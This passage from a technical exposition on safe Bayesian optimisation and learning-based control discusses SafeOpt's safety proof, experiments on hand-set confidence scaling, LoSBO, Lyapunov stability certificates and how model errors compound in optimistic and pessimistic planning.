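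SafeOpt measures only inside the safe set S_n, and only at two kinds of input. A potential maximiser has an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in S_n, so it could be the best safe input. A potential expander is an input that could let SafeOpt certify new inputs as safe if f were as high there as the upper bound allows. Of these, the algorithm picks the input with the widest confidence interval.

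The safety proof is by induction. All inputs in S_0 are safe by assumption. If all inputs in S_{n−1} are safe and x′ joins S_n because of some x in S_{n−1}, then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ ℓ_n(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the lower bound at x, and the third uses the definition of S_n. So if the bounds hold jointly, which happens with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe input.

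The proof does not use the upper bounds, so if they are wrong, the search may miss good inputs but stays safe. But a wrong lower bound can permanently add unsafe inputs to the safe set, because later iterations never lower ℓ_n.

The safe set cannot expand across an unsafe gap. Every input within (f(x) − h)/L of x is safe, so a valid lower bound at x never certifies an input beyond the gap, even if the highest peak lies there. SafeOpt can therefore guarantee only the best input that it can reach safely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the argument to several constraints. A new input must then be certified for every constraint, though different neighbours may certify it for different constraints, and the bounds must hold jointly for all constraint functions.

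### Scaling factors set by hand

People who run SafeOpt rarely compute β_n. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, list implementations that fix it at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of none that used a valid value. They tested how fixing β_n this way affects the safety guarantee.

They first generated 100 functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2, using a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed to contain it for 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the number of failures depended heavily on the function. They report that all readings came from inputs between 0 and 1. Far from these inputs, the bounds allow only values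 between about −2 and 2, while a function of norm 10 can reach 10, so many of the failures may have occurred there.

A violated bound does not always lead to an unsafe trial, because the violation may be on the upper side or far from where the algorithm searches. They therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times per function, with 20 iterations per run. They set each threshold a little below the function's average value and set L to 1.1 times the function's steepest slope. The versions with a norm bound B compute β_n from B with δ = 0.01. The true norm was 10.

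| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the search got from the threshold toward the maximum, as a share of the full distance. LoSBO is an alternative algorithm described below.

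With β = 2, the worst function had 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The text of the paper presents this function as an example without saying that it is the worst of the 100. The average of 3.95% is much lower, but a frequentist guarantee has to hold for each function. For example, in the row for B = 2.5, the average of 0.86% is below δ = 0.01, but one function's rate was 13 times that limit.

An incorrect kernel also caused unsafe runs. Fiedler and colleagues report that a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times too long led to violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The researchers conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is cautious rather than strictly safe.

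### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues see no way at present to derive a norm bound B from realistic engineering knowledge. They therefore propose LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, which keeps the rest of SafeOpt but builds the safe set without the Gaussian process. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x, it adds every input x′ with

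y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

Such an input is safe because f(x) is at least y − E and f falls by at most L|x − x′| between x and x′. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty for any β_n. The model affects only where measurements are taken within the safe set, so users can tune β_n freely.

LoSBO did best in the table, but the test conditions were favourable to it. The noise never exceeded 0.01, on functions of norm 10, so the margin E had almost no effect. E would matter more with larger noise, because LoSBO uses each reading separately and repeated readings don't reduce E. Normally distributed noise has no finite E. The experimenters also computed L from the true function, whereas an engineer has to know it beforehand. Finite data cannot certify L or B, but L has the advantage that engineers can relate it to how sensitive a system is to its settings.

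The method has not been proven to explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to do so on some functions. They also point out that when f(x) is only just above h, noise can push a reading below h and trigger an emergency stop even though the input is safe. To prevent these false alarms, they set E to twice the noise limit in their tests.

### Stability certificates

When a controller acts on a system over time, safety depends on where the system goes as well as on each individual action. A common goal is stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state from anywhere in some region. Engineers usually prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step from a state in the region {s : V(s) ≤ c} lowers V, the system never leaves the region.

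Joint calibration makes it possible to check this condition for an unknown system. The next state lies within β_n σ_n of the predicted one, so the condition holds if V decreases for every next state within those bounds. The check must cover the whole region, which requires a grid and a continuity argument like the one for Gaussian processes.

Here is an example with one state variable, a target of 0, V(s) = |s| and no noise in the system. With the controller running, the model predicts a next state of 0.5s with a bound of ±(0.05 + 0.3s²), which widens away from the data. V decreases for certain if

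0.5|s| + 0.05 + 0.3s² < |s|,

which holds when |s| is between 0.11 and 1.56. From anywhere in the larger interval, the system approaches the interval from −0.11 to 0.11. The certificate cannot promise more than this, because the model is still uncertain by ±0.05 at the target itself.

The certified region is very sensitive to the scaling factor β_n. If β_n doubles, the region shrinks from ±1.56 to ±0.50, and the system is guaranteed only to come within 0.33 of the target. If β_n increases by a factor of 2.05, there is no certificate.

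*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) shows how to obtain such certificates from a statistical model while improving the policy and driving the system to informative states. An action is safe to try if every plausible next state lies in the certified region, because the controller can then bring the system back. The data from these actions narrow the bounds, which can enlarge the region. As in SafeOpt, a single invalid bound can lead the method to certify a region from which the system escapes.

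### Tracking a reference path

Many controllers have to follow a moving target r(t), such as the planned path of a robot arm. Take a system whose state s changes at the rate f(s) + u, where u is the control input. A controller with a learned model can cancel the predicted dynamics and correct the remaining error:

u = −μ_n(s) + (rate of change of r) − k(s − r).

The tracking error e = s − r then changes at the rate f(s) − μ_n(s) − ke. If the model's error is at most ν, the correction −ke is larger in size than the model's error whenever |e| exceeds ν/k, so the tracking error shrinks until it is close to ν/k or below. For example, with a model error of at most 0.5 and a gain of k = 10, the tracking error eventually falls to about 0.05 or less.

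Lederer and colleagues prove a bound of this type in their 2019 paper, using their uniform error bound as ν. The error bound must also hold near the planned path, not just on it, because the system is usually slightly off the path. The result also shows that data should be collected near the path, since the tracking error depends only on the model's accuracy there. Raising k reduces the error without new data, but sensor noise and delays limit how high k can be in real systems.

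### How one-step errors compound

The tracking controller observes the state continuously and corrects errors as they arise. A planner that predicts many steps ahead cannot do this, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

Suppose the model's one-step error is at most e, and the true system, together with its controller, increases the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step. If the predicted state is a distance d_h from the true state after h steps, then

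d_{h+1} ≤ L d_h + e.

The first term is the old gap after one more step of the true dynamics, and the second is the new error. Starting from d_0 = 0 and applying this H times gives

d_H ≤ e (1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e (L^H − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1.

The table uses a one-step error of e = 0.01.

| Growth factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
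| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 | 4 million |

For L = 1.2, reducing the gap after 50 steps from 455 to 0.1 would require a one-step error about 4,550 times smaller. If the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of readings, the model would need about 20 million times as many readings.

A controller can lower the growth factor. If the next state is 1.2s + a and the controller chooses a = −0.5s, each step multiplies distances between states by 0.7. General-purpose formulas often miss this effect. The formula that Curi and colleagues use multiplies separate limits for the system and the controller, which gives 1.75 here (after restoring a square that it omits). It treats the controller's reaction to a change in the state as added error, even when the reaction corrects that change.

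Planning only a few steps ahead also helps. In model predictive control, the system carries out the first action of a plan, observes the new state and plans again, so the gap returns to zero each time. But a short plan can be dangerous if it ends in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) prevent this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* by requiring every plan to end in a set of states where a safe action remains available. They also compute regions that contain the true trajectory with high probability. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a cart that balances a pole.

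### Why β_n enters the growth factor

H-UCRL, the optimistic planner of Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, compares the true system f with a function g chosen from the plausible set. Let s_h be the true state after h steps, s̃_h the planned state and d_h the distance between them. At any state, f and g each lie within β_n σ_n of the mean, so they differ by at most 2β_n σ_n. Therefore

d_{h+1} ≤ L d_h + 2β_n σ_n(s̃_h).

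This contains the uncertainty at the planned state, but the algorithm collects data only at states that the real system visits. To bound the regret, Curi and colleagues need the uncertainty there. If σ_n changes by at most L_σ per unit of distance, σ_n(s̃_h) is at most σ_n(s_h) + L_σ d_h, and

d_{h+1} ≤ (L + 2β_n L_σ) d_h + 2β_n σ_n(s_h).

The scaling factor has moved into the growth factor, so for H steps the regret bound contains roughly the H-th power of β_n.

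This growth can occur. Take a true system f(s) = 0.9s, with β_n = 5 and σ_n(s) = 0.1|s|, and suppose the mean prediction is 1.4s, which is as far from f(s) as the bounds allow. The plausible set then contains g(s) = 1.9s, and 1.9 is the growth factor in the formula. Starting from 0.01, the true state after ten steps is 0.0035, but the planned state under g is 6.1. The plan moves into regions where σ_n is larger, so the planner has a wider range of next states to choose from at every step.

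Restricting the plausible set to smooth functions stops this. If g also has Lipschitz constant L, we can compare f and g at the true state instead:

d_{h+1} ≤ |f(s_h) − g(s_h)| + |g(s_h) − g(s̃_h)| ≤ 2β_n σ_n(s_h) + L d_h.

Now β_n multiplies the one-step error but does not compound. In the example, σ_n(0) = 0 implies g(0) = 0, so a function with Lipschitz constant 0.9 cannot move the planned state beyond 0.0035 after ten steps.

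Curi and colleagues report that a known Lipschitz constant reduces the factor in their regret bound from the H-th power of β_n L_σ to the square root of β_n L_f. They still use the larger set because they consider it impractical to require this constant in advance. Restricting the set would also complicate planning, because choosing a value within the bounds at one state would limit the choices at all the others.

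### Planning for the worst plausible system

A planner can also search the plausible set for the function that gives a policy π the lowest return, J_low(π). Since the true system is in this set, J_low(π) is a lower bound on the policy's true return.

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound to train policies that still work when an opponent disturbs the system. One example is a car that has to brake on a road that may be icy. During training, their algorithm RH-UCRL chooses the policy optimistically and the opponent pessimistically, a combination that Ganguly and colleagues later used with a safety limit. After the last episode, it returns the policy that had the highest pessimistic return in any episode. Because the algorithm selects from all episodes, the bounds must hold in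 all of them together for the reported return to be a valid guarantee.

They also state how many episodes are enough to come within a chosen distance ε of the best worst-case return. This number contains the term β_T^(2H). For ten steps (H = 10), β_T = 5, ε = 1 and modest values of the other constants, it exceeds 10²⁴. Their experiments used ensembles of neural networks and 200 training episodes.

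The experiments covered six simulated robots. To test a policy, Curi and colleagues froze it and trained a new opponent against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL had the highest worst-case returns by a clear margin, and on the inverted pendulum it was the only method that found a robust policy. H-UCRL, which trains without an opponent, did well on average but often failed in the worst case. The worst-case returns are the lowest that a trained opponent achieved, so a stronger opponent might lower them further.

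Pessimism is also useful when no new data can be collected. Rothfuss and colleagues (2023) estimate a controller's return from logged data in this way. Suppose the bounds put the return of controller A between 0.8 and 0.9 and that of controller B between −2 and 5. B has the higher midpoint, but choosing the highest lower bound selects A, with a guaranteed return of 0.8. More generally, let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound and π* the policy that is really best. Then

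J(f, π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π*).

The loss compared with π* is therefore at most J(f, π*) − J_low(π*), the looseness of the bound for π* alone. The logged data need to cover only what a good controller would do. But the looseness compounds over long plans, as it does in optimistic planning. In the example with f(s) = 0.9s, a pessimistic planner has to allow for a state of 6.1 after ten steps.

### The objection that valid bounds are too wide

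Many engineers set β_n by hand because they find valid bounds too wide to use. The SafeOpt experiments partly support this view. With the correct norm bound B, 30% of runs never started, and the algorithm had no unsafe runs in a million, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed about 10,000. But most runs started, and average performance was only about six percentage points lower than with β = 2. The problem becomes severe when the user overestimates B, since doubling it stopped 68% of runs from starting.

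Better noise inequalities would not have helped much in that experiment, because the formula for β_n includes B. With B = 10, the factor is never below 10, five times the usual hand-set value. Better inequalities would also help little in the earlier example with ten readings at x = 0. There, the 2026 bound of Teutsch and colleagues is ±2.79 at x = 1, and ±2.39 of this comes from the norm bound. No treatment of the noise can remove that part, because some function of norm 3 differs from the prediction by that much.

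In 2026 simulations dominated by heavy-tailed noise, Teutsch and colleagues' controller found safe actions from most starting states with the new bound and none with an older one. But their proof does not cover SafeOpt, which chooses each input based on earlier results.

Where the norm bound dominates, narrower bounds require more knowledge about f. For instance, if an engineer knows that the slope of f never exceeds 1, the bound of ±0.35 at x = 0 limits f(1) to an interval of ±1.35, about half the width of the best bound above. LoSBO's results show how much such knowledge can help when it is correct.

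The objection is still largely right for long plans with neural networks. Sukhija and colleagues taught a car to park in 2025 using a hand-tuned weight on uncertainty, so their success is little evidence that the car could have moved under a valid bound. The prospects are better for systems with a stabilising controller, where the growth factor L is below 1 and the total error stays within a fixed multiple of the one-step error, however long the plan. With L = 0.9, that multiple is 10.
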